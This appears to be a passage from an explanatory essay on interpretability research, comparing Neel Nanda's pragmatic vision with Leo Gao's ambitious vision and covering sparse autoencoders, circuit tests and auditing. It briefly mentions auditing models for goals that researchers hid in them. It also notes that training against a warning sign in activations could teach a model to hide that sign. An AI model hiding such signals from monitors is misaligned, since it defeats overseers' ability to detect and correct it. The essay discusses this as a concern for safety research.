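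An audit also needs different people to reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement about its model only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses would produce it. The lowest threshold Mahale considered was 80%, but the most common statement about GPT-2 small came from 41% of analyses. So someone who only wants useful explanations still has a reason to care about uniqueness in an audit.

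### The pragmatic and the ambitious aims

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It starts with the simplest methods and tries more complex ones only if the simple ones fail.

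Nanda's team bases its main argument on its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and thinks it would have made faster progress by testing them on tasks instead of measuring reconstruction error and sparsity. When researchers did test them on tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features mostly failed to generalise better to new kinds of data, though the team had predicted they would. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but thinks people should judge it by results on tasks rather than by approximation error.

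A few days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared full understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements, which reveal only a little of a program at a time. Gao also argued that future AI may be very different from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working.

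Gao also thinks that ambitious research already has good ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. Every current method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest such tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao cites the circuits in weight-sparse models as evidence of progress. Some of them need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the IOI circuit, for a behaviour of similar complexity, has over two dozen whole attention heads. A possible next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1.

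One reply to Gao questions whether full understanding is possible. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model changes the answer, and no one can take in that much detail. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim. Another reply defends the ambitious aim on the grounds that partial methods may stop working once people rely on them. For example, training a model against a warning sign in its activations could teach it to hide the sign. A fuller understanding may be harder to evade. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories.

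Nanda's team has good evidence that lower reconstruction error doesn't make a method useful. This evidence counts less against Gao's proposed tests, which measure the model's behaviour instead. Nanda's team and Gao both want frequent evidence of progress, but they disagree about whether a better score on such a test is valuable before anyone has found a use for it.

Work from 2026 gives some support to both the pragmatic and the ambitious approach. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, but they helped researchers trace a fault to its training data, which supports the pragmatic approach. In support of the ambitious approach, Goodfire decomposed a whole language model, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions of single weights. However, Goodfire's decomposition fails under a long adversarial search, and most of the weights failed the test. The pragmatic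 approach seems better for finding and fixing particular problems today. Showing that a large model lacks a dangerous behaviour would require something much closer to what Gao wants, which no current method provides.
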